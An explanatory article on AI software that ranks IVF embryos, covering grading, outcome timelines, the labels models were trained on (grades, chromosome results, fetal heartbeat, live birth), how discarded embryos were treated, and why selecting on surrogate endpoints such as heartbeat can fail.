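# AI embryo selection in IVF and the use of proxies for live birth

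## How IVF embryos are chosen and when the outcome is known

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which a clinic collects eggs from the ovaries, fertilizes them in a laboratory and places an embryo in the womb. It accounted for about one in 31 births in the United Kingdom in 2024, according to the British fertility regulator HFEA's yearly statistics, *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026). American clinics reported 100,158 IVF babies for the same year, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) release *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026).

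One round of treatment often yields several embryos, and clinics now usually transfer them one at a time. Embryologists, the laboratory specialists who fertilize the eggs and look after the embryos, decide which to transfer first. Most still decide by eye, as Dirican reports in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (2026), but companies and research groups have built software that ranks embryos from photographs or video.

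### From egg retrieval to transfer

An IVF cycle begins with a week or two of hormone injections, which make several eggs ripen instead of the usual one. A doctor then removes the eggs with a needle. *A prospective pilot study on DACHAO intervention for improving embryo quality metrics* gives a typical timetable for the next steps. Four to six hours after retrieval, the embryologist mixes the eggs with sperm or injects a single sperm into each. At 16 to 18 hours, a fertilized egg shows two small nuclei, one from each parent. On days two and three, the embryologist counts the cells and looks for uneven sizes and fragments. By about 116 hours, on day five, a healthy embryo should be a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells with a clump inside it. Slower embryos reach this stage on day six or seven.

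Some embryos are lost at each of these checks. The 581 couples in *The reproductive potential of vitrified-warmed euploid embryos declines following repeated uterine transfers* sought treatment that included PGT-A, a chromosome test on a few cells from the blastocyst. Retrieval yielded 13.4 eggs on average. About 75% of the eggs were mature, 76% of the mature eggs fertilized, and 62% of the fertilized eggs became blastocysts. Together, these rates give fewer than five blastocysts from thirteen eggs. A third of the couples had no blastocyst to test. Of the 1,641 blastocysts tested, about half were euploid, meaning they had the normal number of chromosomes. Most of the others were aneuploid, with an abnormal number, or had a mixture of normal and abnormal cells. Results vary considerably between laboratories and patients. In *Diminished ovarian reserve is associated to euploidy rate*, only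 48% of embryos reached the blastocyst stage.

A patient's cohort is the set of embryos from one egg retrieval. The embryologist picks one blastocyst from it, and a doctor passes it into the womb through a thin tube. Transferring two at once raises the chance of twins, who face a higher risk of premature birth and death. In 2024, 84% of British transfers used a single embryo, according to the HFEA. The laboratory freezes the other usable blastocysts, and the patient can return for them if the first transfer fails or if she wants another child. Some clinics freeze the whole cohort first, for example while they wait for chromosome results. Frozen transfers made up 48% of British IVF cycles in 2024. Freezing now destroys few embryos. Dirican cites a series of 3,439 frozen transfers in which 99.5% of blastocysts survived warming.

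When the rest of the cohort is frozen, a ranking mostly determines the order of transfers. Dirican concludes that, assuming a patient eventually receives every viable embryo, changing the order cannot affect whether she has a baby. But Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* (2026) that many couples stop treatment after one or more failures. For these couples, a poor order can mean no child. Those who continue lose weeks or months with each failure. Maresca and colleagues therefore want ranking methods judged by time to live birth, meaning the time or number of transfers a patient needs to have a baby.

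### The Gardner grade

Embryologists record an embryo's appearance as a morphology grade. ASRM's *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026), a committee opinion, lists the Gardner system among the three most common for blastocysts in the United States. A Gardner grade has a number and two letters. The number, from 1 to 6, stands for expansion, which is how far the fluid-filled cavity has grown and whether the embryo has begun to hatch from its shell. The first letter is for the inner cell mass, the clump of cells that develops into the fetus, and the second is for the outer layer, or trophectoderm, which forms much of the placenta. Both letters run from A (best) to C (worst).

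A blastocyst graded 4AB on the scale in *Optimal parameters for determining the LH surge* has expanded until its shell is very thin (4). Its inner cell mass has many tightly packed cells (A), and its outer layer is a loose sheet of few cells (B).

Embryos often have the same grade. In *Effect of Age and Embryo Morphology on Live Birth Rate After Transfer*, 10.3% of embryos were graded AA, 16.7% CC, and almost half BB. Clinics also group the letters into quality bands, but not all in the same way. That paper classes a blastocyst with a B inner cell mass and a C outer layer as "poor". *Trophectoderm, Inner Cell Mass, and Expansion Status for Live Birth Prediction*, which found that the outer layer predicted birth better than the other two parts of the grade, classes the same letters as "good", the middle of three bands. Records pooled from several clinics contain such mismatches.

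Two embryologists may grade the same embryo differently. In *Morphology vs morphokinetics*, two embryologists gave the same Gardner grade in 55 of 99 cases. Their kappa was 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about the inner cell mass.

Embryologists can grade an embryo differently and still agree on which one to transfer first, so it is more informative to compare their choices. Dirican describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one day-five embryo in 100 cases. All ten picked the same embryo in only half of the cases, though any two of them will on average have agreed more often, since a single dissenter breaks unanimity. Even so, for a fair number of patients, the embryo transferred first depends on which embryologist chooses it. ESHRE's *The Istanbul consensus update 2024* (2024), a draft of the European professional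 society's grading criteria, still describes the assessment as "largely subjective".

### The calendar of outcomes

After a transfer the news arrives in stages, and at each stage something can still go wrong.

| Signal | When it is available | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy hormone in the blood | About two weeks after transfer | The pregnancy ends before a scan can show it |
| Heartbeat on ultrasound | Six to nine weeks of pregnancy | Miscarriage or stillbirth |
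| Live birth | About nine months after transfer | Health problems that appear later |
| Cumulative live birth | Months to years after egg retrieval | The patient stops with embryos still frozen |
| The child's health | Years after birth | Effects that show only in adulthood |

Implantation is the embryo's attachment to the womb. Some studies infer it from the hormone test and others wait for an ultrasound scan, so two "implantation rates" may not measure the same thing. Definitions of clinical pregnancy also vary. *Reporting success in ART* (Kieu and Polyakov, 2021) defines it as a pregnancy sac on ultrasound, with or without a heartbeat, but the main trials of AI selection required a heartbeat. Doctors count the weeks of pregnancy from about two weeks before fertilization, so a scan at six to nine weeks takes place only about three to six weeks after the transfer.

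Most embryos that fail do so before the pregnancy scan. For fresh transfers in the UK in 2023, HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2023* gives a pregnancy rate of 31% per embryo transferred and a preliminary birth rate of 25%. Roughly 69 embryos in 100 had failed by the scan, and about six more, a fifth of the pregnancies, failed afterwards. New Zealand lost a similar share of pregnancies in 2022, when ANZARD, the registry for Australia and New Zealand, recorded 2,574 clinical pregnancies and 2,048 live births there. Miscarriage is more common at older ages. SART's *National Summary Report 2023* (2025), which collects results from American clinics, gives miscarriage rates after a first transfer ranging from 12.6% in women under 35 to 27.6% in women over 42.

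Live birth rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated per embryo transferred or per egg retrieval. In Britain in 2024, the rate per embryo transferred was 30% overall, 38% for patients aged 18 to 34 and 8% for those aged 43 to 44. A rate per egg retrieval also counts patients who never had an embryo to transfer, and it includes births from later transfers of frozen embryos. SART reports that 39.4% of retrievals among American women under 35 led to a birth at the first transfer, and about 53% did when later transfers were included. For women over 42, the rate including later transfers was about 4%.

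This last kind of figure is the cumulative live birth rate, which registries measure over different time windows. SART counts only transfers within a year of the retrieval, according to MDedge. In Australia and New Zealand, 37.1% of women had a baby from their first complete cycle and at least 53.6% after three, according to 2021 data in UNSW's *One in three women have a baby in their first IVF cycle* (2023). *Predicting personalized cumulative live birth rate after a complete in vitro fertilization* reports a much higher rate of 58.1% per complete cycle, based on 32,306 Chinese cycles with a median age of 31. Of those cycles, 90.9% produced usable embryos, so most of the cycles that failed had embryos to transfer.

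Parents want a healthy child, so the child's health matters as an outcome as well as the birth. The evidence on children mostly concerns techniques such as freezing, rather than the choice among embryos. Dirican cites a Belgian cohort of 1,072 children born from frozen embryos. Their health at birth and rate of malformations did not differ meaningfully from those of children born from fresh transfers.

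### How a model learns to rank embryos

An image model is a program with many adjustable values, often millions. Its developers start with stored photographs of embryos or time-lapse films taken inside the incubator. They label each example with the output they want for that embryo, such as "heartbeat" or "no heartbeat". The model turns the pixels into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The scores are meaningless at first, but a training procedure compares them with the labels, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers do not have to specify which features of an embryo matter.

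A program with that many values can memorize its examples. To catch this, developers divide the records into a training set, a validation set for choosing among versions of the model, and a test set that they don't use until the end (Kragh and Karstoft, *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, 2021). All the embryos of one couple have to go into the same set, because siblings resemble each other and a model trained on one would have an unfair advantage when tested on another.

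A ranking orders the embryos in a cohort by score, so scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give the same ranking as 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30. Telling a patient that her embryo has a 40% chance of success is a different task, which Kragh and Karstoft call prediction. It requires scores that match real success rates.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide to either task. If 30% of transfers succeed, a program that always answers "no" is right 70% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen embryo that succeeded a higher score than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* reports that a model chose correctly in 70.1% of 1,681 pairs of embryos and had an AUC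 of 0.70.

The two embryos in a random pair used to define AUC generally come from different patients, while an embryologist compares embryos from the same patient. Kragh and Karstoft give the patient's age as an example. Adding age to a model can raise its AUC because younger patients succeed more often, but it may not change the order of embryos within a cohort, since the patient's age is the same for all of them.

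### Outcomes that come late and outcomes that never exist

A model's ground truth is the actual outcome it is meant to predict. In embryo selection, that would be whether a given embryo, once transferred to the womb, led to a live birth. Anyone who wants to train a model on this outcome must wait about nine months after the embryo is chosen for the birth, and longer for complete records. In June 2026, the HFEA still marked births from treatments begun in 2024 as preliminary because it had not yet received and checked all the clinics' reports.

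Most embryos never have a known outcome because they are never transferred. Embryologists discard the ones that look unfit, and after a successful transfer the remaining embryos may stay frozen permanently. One widely tested model's training dataset contained 115,832 embryos. ASRM notes that 14,644 of them, about one in eight, had been transferred with a known outcome. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes exist only for the cases an earlier decision-maker chose.

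The lack of outcomes for untransferred embryos also makes it hard to compare software fairly with embryologists. *Towards Automation in IVF* compared a model's rankings with embryologists' choices in 202 cycles where the patient had at least two euploid blastocysts. In 29% of the cycles, the embryologists' choice had led to a live birth, but the model ranked an untransferred sibling embryo highest. The records cannot show whether that sibling would also have led to a live birth.

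Developers have mostly trained their models to predict proxies, which are measurable signals used in place of live birth. A fetal heartbeat can be detected about seven months before birth, but, like live birth, it can be observed only for transferred embryos. Embryologists can grade every blastocyst in a cohort, and a laboratory can test the chromosomes of every one it biopsies, including those never transferred. Both results are available in time to guide the choice of embryo, though one with a good grade and normal chromosomes can still fail to implant.

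## What the algorithms were trained to predict

Developers have trained embryo-ranking software to predict the embryologist's grade, the chromosome result, the fetal heartbeat and, less often, live birth. Each of these is closer than the one before to what patients want, but is known for fewer embryos. Developers who chose heartbeat or live birth also had to decide whether and how to include untransferred embryos in the training data.

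### Embryologists' grades

*Deep learning enables robust assessment and selection of human blastocysts* (Khosravi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2019) describes STORK, a model from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. It classifies still pictures of blastocysts taken 110 hours after insemination. For most embryos, the researchers had pictures at several focal depths, up to seven, and they gave the embryo the class that the model assigned to the majority of its pictures.

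The collection covered 10,148 embryos, all of which the clinic's embryologists had graded on a scale close to Gardner's. The team sorted the grades into three classes according to how often embryos of each grade had led to a pregnancy. Grades with a pregnancy rate above 58% became "good", and those below 35% became "poor". Grades at around 50%, which the experts debated, became "fair". The labels therefore reflected only the average pregnancy rate for each grade, so an embryo graded 3AA counted as good even if its own transfer had failed.

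Khosravi and colleagues then dropped all 4,062 fair embryos from training, along with unreadable pictures and enough poor embryos to balance the two remaining groups. That left 877 good and 887 poor embryos, about 17% of the collection. Leaving out the fair embryos makes training easier, but embryologists seldom need help telling a good blastocyst from a poor one. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) argues that such broad categories do little to help find the best embryo in a group of similar quality.

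The developers wanted to remove the disagreement between embryologists. When they asked five embryologists from three clinics to grade 394 embryos, all five agreed on the quality group for only 89. A model gives the same picture the same grade every time, but it cannot correct a mistake that most embryologists share, because it learns the mistake from their labels.

The grades carried some information about births. Khosravi and colleagues trained STORK only on embryos graded good or poor, then ran it on 640 graded fair. The live birth rate was 61.4% for those it classed as good and 50.9% for those it classed as poor, so its classifications predicted live birth slightly better than chance.

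A group in Boston also used embryologists' labels, but trained its model to predict how an embryo would develop over the next two days. In *Deep learning mediated single time-point image-based prediction of embryo developmental outcome*, Kanakasabapathy, Thirumalaraju and colleagues (2020) gave their network an image of each embryo at 70 hours, on day three. The label was an embryologist's classification of the same embryo at 113 hours, on day five. The five classes ranged from an embryo that had stopped developing to a blastocyst good enough to freeze. All 2,449 embryos had a label, whether or not they were transferred.

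The network produces five probabilities, one for each class, but a ranking needs a single number. The researchers combined the five with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on breeding:

1. The search starts with 100 random sets of five weights.
2. It checks how often each set puts an embryo of the best available class at the top of a patient's cohort.
3. It keeps the 20 most successful sets, mixes and slightly alters them to make a new population, and repeats until all the sets score equally well.

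This method needs a label for every sibling embryo. Grades can be given to all of them, but heartbeat results are rarely available for each one. The method let the researchers train directly on the choice an embryologist makes between one patient's embryos. However, the "best" embryo was the one that looked best on day five, and the training used no pregnancy results.

Kanakasabapathy and colleagues worked this way because some clinics, particularly where resources are limited, transfer embryos on day three, when they show few features to grade. Time-lapse incubators might help, but many clinics cannot afford them. The Boston group also studied day-five embryos in *Performance of a deep learning based neural network* (Bormann, Kanakasabapathy and colleagues, 2020).

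### Chromosome results

A chromosome result comes from a laboratory test, so it depends less on an embryologist's visual judgment. Ploidy models estimate from images whether an embryo is euploid, and their developers hope to offer some of the same information without a biopsy. Selntigia, Maresca and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Learning Models* that PGT-A is invasive, costly and unavailable to some patients. ASRM suggests that software could eventually become an alternative for patients who want the test.

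ERICA, the Embryo Ranking Intelligent Classification Algorithm, uses a single still image of a blastocyst. Kragh and Karstoft list the patient's age, the age of the blastocyst and laboratory settings as further inputs. They list its outcome as a combination of ploidy and the pregnancy hormone test, although the same embryo can have a good result on one and a bad result on the other.

BELA, a later model from Weill Cornell, uses time-lapse video to predict the quality score an embryologist would give the blastocyst. It then estimates the chance of euploidy from that predicted score and the patient's age. The final target is a laboratory result, but the video affects the estimate only through the predicted human grade. Because sibling embryos share the same patient age, their ranking depends only on that grade.

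Chromosome labels are also incomplete. Laboratories biopsy blastocysts, so embryos that stop developing earlier have no result, and neither do the embryos of patients who did not have the test. A ploidy model is therefore trained on a selected group of embryos, though a broader one than those chosen for transfer.

### Fetal heartbeat

Most of the best-known systems were trained to predict whether a scan would find a fetal heartbeat. *Deep learning as a predictive tool for fetal heart pregnancy* (Tran, Cooke and colleagues, 2019) introduced IVY, which Harrison.ai developed with the clinic group Virtus Health. Its input is the whole time-lapse video of an embryo up to day five. Earlier time-lapse software relied on staff to note the times of chosen events, such as cell divisions. Tran and colleagues argued that a few such measurements leave most of the video unused and vary with the person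 taking them. They wanted a model that made no assumptions about which events matter.

They collected videos of 10,638 embryos from eight laboratories in four countries and sorted them by these rules:

- **Positive:** a scan at seven weeks or later showed a heartbeat after a single transfer, or as many heartbeats as embryos after a multiple transfer.
- **Negative:** the transfer led to no pregnancy or no heartbeat.
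- **Also negative:** the laboratory had discarded the embryo because of failed or abnormal fertilization, grossly abnormal appearance or an aneuploid test result.
- **Unknown:** a multiple transfer produced some heartbeats, but fewer than the number of embryos.
- **Pending:** the embryo was still in the freezer.

The researchers trained and tested IVY on only the 8,836 positive and negative embryos. *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence* (Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same line of work, breaks this number down. Clinics had transferred 1,773 of the embryos, of which 694 produced a heartbeat, and had discarded the other 7,063. About 87% of IVY's examples of failure were therefore embryos that had never been transferred.

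Some of those labels are certain, because an egg that never fertilized cannot become a baby. Others depend on an embryologist's judgment that an embryo looked too abnormal to use. Silver, Feder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Driven Prediction of Embryo Implantation Probability Using IVF Time-lapse Imaging* that a model trained on such labels learns to predict embryologists' decisions as well as implantation. They consider the decisions easier to predict because embryologists follow known criteria. This affects how to interpret IVY's accuracy figures.

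### How iDAScore used discarded embryos

Vitrolife, which makes time-lapse incubators, used the same labelling scheme for iDAScore version 1. Berntsen and colleagues gathered records from 18 clinics, including all those that had supplied IVY. Their final dataset, introduced above, contained 115,832 embryos. Of these, 14,644 were transfers with known outcomes, 4,337 with a heartbeat and 10,307 without. The other 101,188 had been discarded, including 1,610 with an aneuploid test result. The researchers gave every discarded embryo the same label as a transferred embryo that had failed, an assumed label known as a pseudo-label.

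Fewer than 4% of the embryos in this dataset led to a fetal heartbeat. Developers can compensate for such an imbalance by showing a model some kinds of example more often than others. Berntsen and colleagues compared three mixtures of examples. They trained each version five times, each time using four-fifths of the training data and checking the result on the remaining fifth.

| Heartbeat | Transferred, no heartbeat | Discarded | AUC among transferred embryos | AUC among all embryos |
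|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.680 | 0.903 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.686 | 0.907 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.687 | 0.954 |

Adding discarded embryos to the training data made the model much better at recognizing embryos that embryologists would reject, but did not significantly change how well it separated successes from failures among transferred embryos. Berntsen and colleagues still chose the third mixture because they wanted software that could score a whole cohort without help from staff. A model that was never trained on embryos that stopped dividing on day three, for example, scores them unpredictably, so staff have to remove them first.

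The dataset left out another 23,002 embryos because they were still frozen. These had been good enough to keep, and they outnumbered the transferred embryos with a known outcome. The labelled data therefore had many embryos from the bottom of the cohorts and some from the top, but fewer of the usable siblings in between. Some of these siblings were included, since 7,596 of the transferred embryos had previously been frozen. The choice between a patient's first and second usable embryo matters most, but the records seldom include an outcome for both.

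Transferring more than one embryo at a time also distorts the labels. Suppose a clinic transfers two embryos, each with an independent 30% chance of a heartbeat. Both fail 49% of the time, both succeed 9% of the time, and exactly one succeeds 42% of the time. The rules exclude the last group because nobody can tell which embryo succeeded. Among the remaining embryos, the success rate is about 16% instead of 30%. Multiple-embryo transfers are more common among some patients and at some clinics, so a model may partly learn to recognize those groups. Berntsen and colleagues excluded only 754 embryos for this reason, but the number was far larger for the next version of the model.

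In *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection across multiple days*, Lassen, Kragh and colleagues (2023) describe iDAScore version 2. They began with 249,635 embryos from 22 clinics and removed 50,392 that were still frozen, 13,198 from multiple transfers with mixed results and 3,192 that clinics had lost track of. After a few exclusions for age, 181,428 embryos remained, of which 33,687 had been transferred and had a known outcome and 147,741 had been discarded.

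Version 2 still treated discards as failures, but Lassen and colleagues changed several other things:

- **Age of the embryo:** version 1 scored embryos on day five or later. Version 2 also handles days two and three, with separate networks for the younger embryos. In early experiments, separate networks worked better than a single one for all ages.
- **Balance of failures:** training showed discards and failed transfers equally often, where version 1 had shown four discards for every failed transfer.
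- **Calibration:** the researchers adjusted the scores for each day to match heartbeat rates among transferred embryos. This corrected for the artificial mixture used in training. They then converted the result to a scale from 1.0 to 9.9, so that nobody would mistake it for a patient's personal chance.
- **Separation of siblings:** version 1 had assigned embryos to the training and test sets one by one, so siblings could end up on both sides. Version 2 kept all the embryos from one treatment together.

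Lassen and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded embryos might have implanted. Nobody can count these errors from the records.

### Other ways to handle untransferred embryos

The simplest alternative is to train only on transferred embryos. Life Whisperer, from the company Presagen, predicts a heartbeat from a still picture of a blastocyst, and Lassen and colleagues list it among the models trained this way. All its labels are real outcomes, but an embryologist must first decide which embryos are fit for transfer. MAIA, a Brazilian model, is similar. *MAIA platform for routine clinical testing* (Nicolielo, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained it on 1,015 blastocyst images to predict a pregnancy sac with a heartbeat. They used local records because they doubted that imported software would suit the ethnic mix of Brazilian patients.

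The model from the American company Alife ranks still images of blastocysts and was trained on pregnancy results. Its developers also labelled untransferred embryos as failures. According to Lassen and colleagues, PGT-A had found these embryos to be aneuploid. A PGT-A result is a more reliable basis for a label than an embryologist's opinion of how an embryo looks. But the labels combine two outcomes, aneuploidy and failure to implant, and a model can score well by predicting only aneuploidy.

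A developer can also use untransferred embryos without assuming whether they would have implanted. Silver and colleagues, at the Israeli company Embryonics, had 8,789 videos but only 272 with a known implantation result. They trained their model, Ubar, in three stages. They first trained a network to compress and rebuild video frames, which requires no labels. They then trained a second network to predict embryologists' grades for 4,087 videos from the compressed frames. Last, they gave the second network a new output and trained it on the 272 known results.

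This approach avoids labeling an embryo a failure when it was never transferred, but it left only 272 embryos with real outcomes to learn from. An unusually high share of them had implanted (216, or 79%, compared with 30% of the transferred embryos in iDAScore version 1), so the model had only 56 examples of embryos that failed after transfer.

*Pseudo contrastive labeling for predicting IVF embryo developmental potential* (2022) takes another approach, which Lassen and colleagues describe as "pseudo soft labeling". A soft label is a number between 0 and 1, so it can represent uncertainty about an embryo that a hard label would record as a definite failure. The number still has to be based on an assumption, because there is no outcome to check it against.

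### Live birth

Few developers have trained their models to predict live birth. In 2021 Kragh and Karstoft compared 13 studies of models that used embryo images to predict pregnancy-related outcomes. Six used fetal heartbeat as the target and four used live birth. All four live-birth models worked from still images, and two of them also used details such as the patient's age and weight.

Even "live birth" did not mean the same thing in all four studies. In one, the only failures were miscarriages in which tests of the pregnancy tissue had found abnormal chromosomes, so the model learned to separate births from one type of miscarriage. Its training data included no embryos that failed to implant, although these make up most failed transfers.

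Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict the outcome of live birth*, trained a model to predict live birth from time-lapse data on more than 10,000 embryos from treatments in 2018 and 2019. They chose this endpoint because they believed earlier work had stopped at blastocyst formation or clinical pregnancy, although the four models in Kragh and Karstoft's comparison had already used live birth with still images.

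Khosravi and colleagues also tried to train a network on birth outcomes while developing STORK. It could not reliably distinguish embryos that led to a birth from those that did not, and they concluded that appearance alone was not enough to predict birth. A larger dataset or full video might give a different result.

The newest live-birth model, described in *Predicting Live Birth After Fresh Embryo Transfer in IVF/ICSI* (Shahzad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives one probability for the whole treatment cycle, to help doctors advise patients before a transfer. The study used 616 cycles from a hospital in Wuhan, of which 251 ended in a birth. The model's inputs are hormone levels, ages, drug doses, embryo counts and the grades of the transferred embryos, with no images.

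The grades are the only ones of those inputs that differ between sibling embryos. Shahzad and colleagues gave the outer layer's grade twice the weight of the inner cell mass's because it was more strongly associated with birth in their records, so a 4BA blastocyst scores higher than a 4AB. The 616 cycles span almost eight years at one hospital, which illustrates how slowly birth labels can accumulate outside large clinic networks.

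### The case for heartbeat

One reason to train on fetal heartbeat rather than live birth is that heartbeat data are easier to collect. A scan can show a heartbeat weeks after the transfer, while the clinic is still in contact with the patient. She then usually moves to maternity care, and the clinic has to follow up to learn whether she had a live birth. If it gets no reply, the dataset has no live-birth label for that transfer.

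Developers train on old records, and most of the pregnancies have ended by then, so it matters less that a proxy is available sooner than a birth result. Version 1 of iDAScore used treatments from 2011 to 2019 and was published in 2022. Training on live births would have excluded few of those embryos because of the wait, provided the clinics had recorded the results. The delay matters more to a company that wants to update its model every few months or check it soon after a laboratory changes its methods.

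An earlier endpoint than live birth also leaves less time for losses unrelated to the embryo. Afnan and colleagues note that whether a viable embryo leads to a birth depends partly on factors such as the mother's health. A miscarriage with an unrelated cause would be a misleading label for the embryo's image.

Factors other than the embryo's quality also affect the heartbeat label. The womb lining can prevent a healthy embryo from implanting, and freezing can damage an embryo after imaging ends. Berntsen and colleagues suspected that thawing and the preparation of the womb explained why their model did worse on frozen transfers. Selntigia and colleagues point out that euploid embryos have a lower risk of miscarriage, so some pregnancies that end after the scan are lost because of the embryo. In those cases the heartbeat label records a success where the birth label would correctly record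 a failure.

The Wuhan records contain 45 miscarriages and 251 births, so about 15% of the pregnancies that lasted beyond a positive hormone test were lost. This is somewhat lower than the HFEA's figure of about a fifth of pregnancies lost after the scan. If Shahzad and colleagues had used heartbeat as their target instead of live birth, at most 45 of their 616 labels (7%) would have changed.

A model trained to predict fetal heartbeat may still be poor at distinguishing pregnancies that will miscarry after a heartbeat is detected from those that will lead to a birth. Selntigia and colleagues report a study by Bori and colleagues that compared iDAScore version 2 scores after treatment without PGT-A. The average was 6.6 for embryos that ended in miscarriage and 6.9 for those that led to a birth. Scores within each group varied much more than the averages differed, with standard deviations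 above 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random embryo from the birth group would outscore a random one from the miscarriage group only about 54% of the time.

This weak separation does not prove that training on births would work better, because the signs of a later miscarriage may not be visible in a five-day-old embryo. To find out, researchers would have to train the same network twice on the same transferred embryos, once to predict the proxy and once to predict live birth, and compare how well the two versions predict births.

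For systems whose training data included discarded embryos, the choice between heartbeat and live birth affected relatively few labels. If a fifth of the 4,337 pregnancies with a heartbeat in the iDAScore version 1 dataset ended in a loss, using live birth would have changed about 870 labels. The same dataset contained 101,188 discarded embryos whose outcomes were assumed. Most of those assumptions were probably correct, but they mostly trained the model to reject embryos that embryologists were already rejecting.

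| System | Input | Target | Labelled embryos | Untransferred embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORK | Still pictures, day five | Good or poor grade | 1,764, after removing fair grades | Graded in the same way as transferred ones |
| Boston day-three model | Still picture, day three | Embryologist's class on day five | 2,449 | Classified in the same way as transferred ones |
| ERICA | Still picture, patient and laboratory data | Ploidy and pregnancy hormone test | Blastocysts with a test result | Chromosome result can serve as the label |
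| BELA | Time-lapse video, patient's age | Ploidy, by way of a predicted quality score | Biopsied blastocysts | Chromosome result serves as the label |
| IVY | Time-lapse video | Heartbeat | 8,836, of which 1,773 transferred | Discards counted as failures; frozen embryos left out |
| iDAScore version 1 | Time-lapse video | Heartbeat | 115,832, of which 14,644 transferred | Discards counted as failures; frozen embryos left out |
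| iDAScore version 2 | Time-lapse video, from day two | Heartbeat | 181,428, of which 33,687 transferred | As in version 1, but with less weight on discards |
| Life Whisperer | Still picture of a blastocyst | Heartbeat | Transferred embryos only | Left out |
| Alife's model | Still picture of a blastocyst | Clinical pregnancy | Transferred embryos and aneuploid ones | Aneuploid embryos counted as failures |
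| Ubar | Time-lapse video | Heartbeat | 272 with an outcome, 4,087 with a grade | Used in earlier training stages, without an assumed outcome |
| Model by Shahzad and colleagues | Clinical data and grades | Live birth per cycle | 616 cycles, not single embryos | Included only in counts of the patient's embryos |

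## Why selecting on a good predictor can fail

A model that predicts fetal heartbeat well will usually rank embryos reasonably well for live birth too. But it can still rank the wrong one of a patient's embryos first if some pregnancies are less likely than others to last, and its scores may be wrong for kinds of embryo that clinics rarely transfer. Even a perfect ranking has limited benefit, because chance and the mother's health affect every transfer, and a patient who eventually uses all her embryos may have the same chance of a baby whichever is transferred first.

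### When more heartbeats mean fewer births

A pregnancy has to reach the heartbeat scan before it can reach birth, so an embryo's chance of birth is a product:

P(birth) = P(heartbeat) × P(birth given heartbeat)

Suppose embryo A has a 0.60 chance of a heartbeat and, if there is one, a 0.75 chance of birth, so its overall chance of birth is 0.45. Embryo B has chances of 0.55 and 0.90, which give 0.495. A perfect heartbeat model ranks A first, although B is more likely to become a baby.

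This kind of mistake mostly happens when embryos have similar chances of producing a heartbeat. A's chance of a heartbeat is 1.09 times B's, but B's pregnancy is 1.2 times as likely to last after that, so B is more likely to lead to a birth. If the chances of a heartbeat were 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B, B would be the better choice only if its pregnancy were more than twice as likely to last as A's. Only about a fifth of British pregnancies end after the scan, so gaps that wide are probably uncommon between sibling embryos, except where one has abnormal chromosomes. If every sibling's pregnancy were equally likely to last, ranking by heartbeat and ranking by birth would give the same order.

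The same problem arises in trials that count heartbeats instead of births. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict test for such substitutes. A valid surrogate is one for which a test of "no difference between the treatments" is also a valid test of "no difference" in the true endpoint. In practice, this requires the true outcome to be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known. The surrogate must also carry some information about the true outcome. Prentice wrote the condition in terms of failure rates over time. For a trial of embryo selection, it amounts to:

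P(birth given heartbeat, software chose) = P(birth given heartbeat, embryologist chose)

Suppose embryos chosen by software produce 50 heartbeats per 100 transfers and those chosen by embryologists produce 48. If 80% of the pregnancies with a heartbeat end in a live birth in both groups, the software group has 40 births and the embryologist group has 38.4. But if the rates are 76% for the software group and 82% for the embryologist group, the totals are 38 and 39.4. The software then increases heartbeats but reduces births, even though a heartbeat makes birth more likely. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this reversal the surrogate paradox. They showed that it can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal criteria in the literature.

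One reason is that Prentice asked only whether a surrogate reveals a difference between treatments, not which treatment is better. Suppose embryos of grades 1, 2 and 3 have birth chances of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.55, whichever method selects them. One method always selects a grade 2 embryo, so its average grade is 2 and half its transfers lead to a birth. Another selects grade 3 embryos 55% of the time and grade 1 embryos 45% of the time. Its average grade is higher, at 2.1, but only about 35% of its transfers lead to a birth. The grade meets Prentice's condition, but comparing average grades would favor the worse method.

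*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

1. Higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes.
2. The new treatment is at least as likely as the old one to push the surrogate above any given value, and does not merely raise its average.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who received the new treatment do at least as well as the others.

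The method that mixes grades 1 and 3 breaks condition 2. When the proxy is a heartbeat, condition 1 holds because there can be no birth without one, and a trial can check condition 2 within weeks. Condition 3 requires pregnancies that follow the software's choices to be at least as likely to end in a birth as the others, which can be checked only by waiting for the births.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate can be valid for one comparison and useless for another. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of two blood pressure drugs, but not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, heartbeat could be an adequate endpoint for comparing two versions of an image model with similar training. It is a poor endpoint for comparing an image model with a chromosome test, because the test is meant partly to reduce miscarriages.

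A surrogate outcome measured later in pregnancy leaves less room for error, because fewer pregnancies can still fail. *Study design flaws and statistical challenges in evaluating fertility treatments* recommends live birth as the usual main outcome for trials of clinical effectiveness. It also finds the argument for using viable pregnancy at 12 weeks instead reasonable, because few losses happen after that. Many trials stop earlier. *The presence, clarity, and consistency of definitions in pregnancy outcomes* found that only a third of 1,425 infertility trials published between 2012 and 2023 reported live births.

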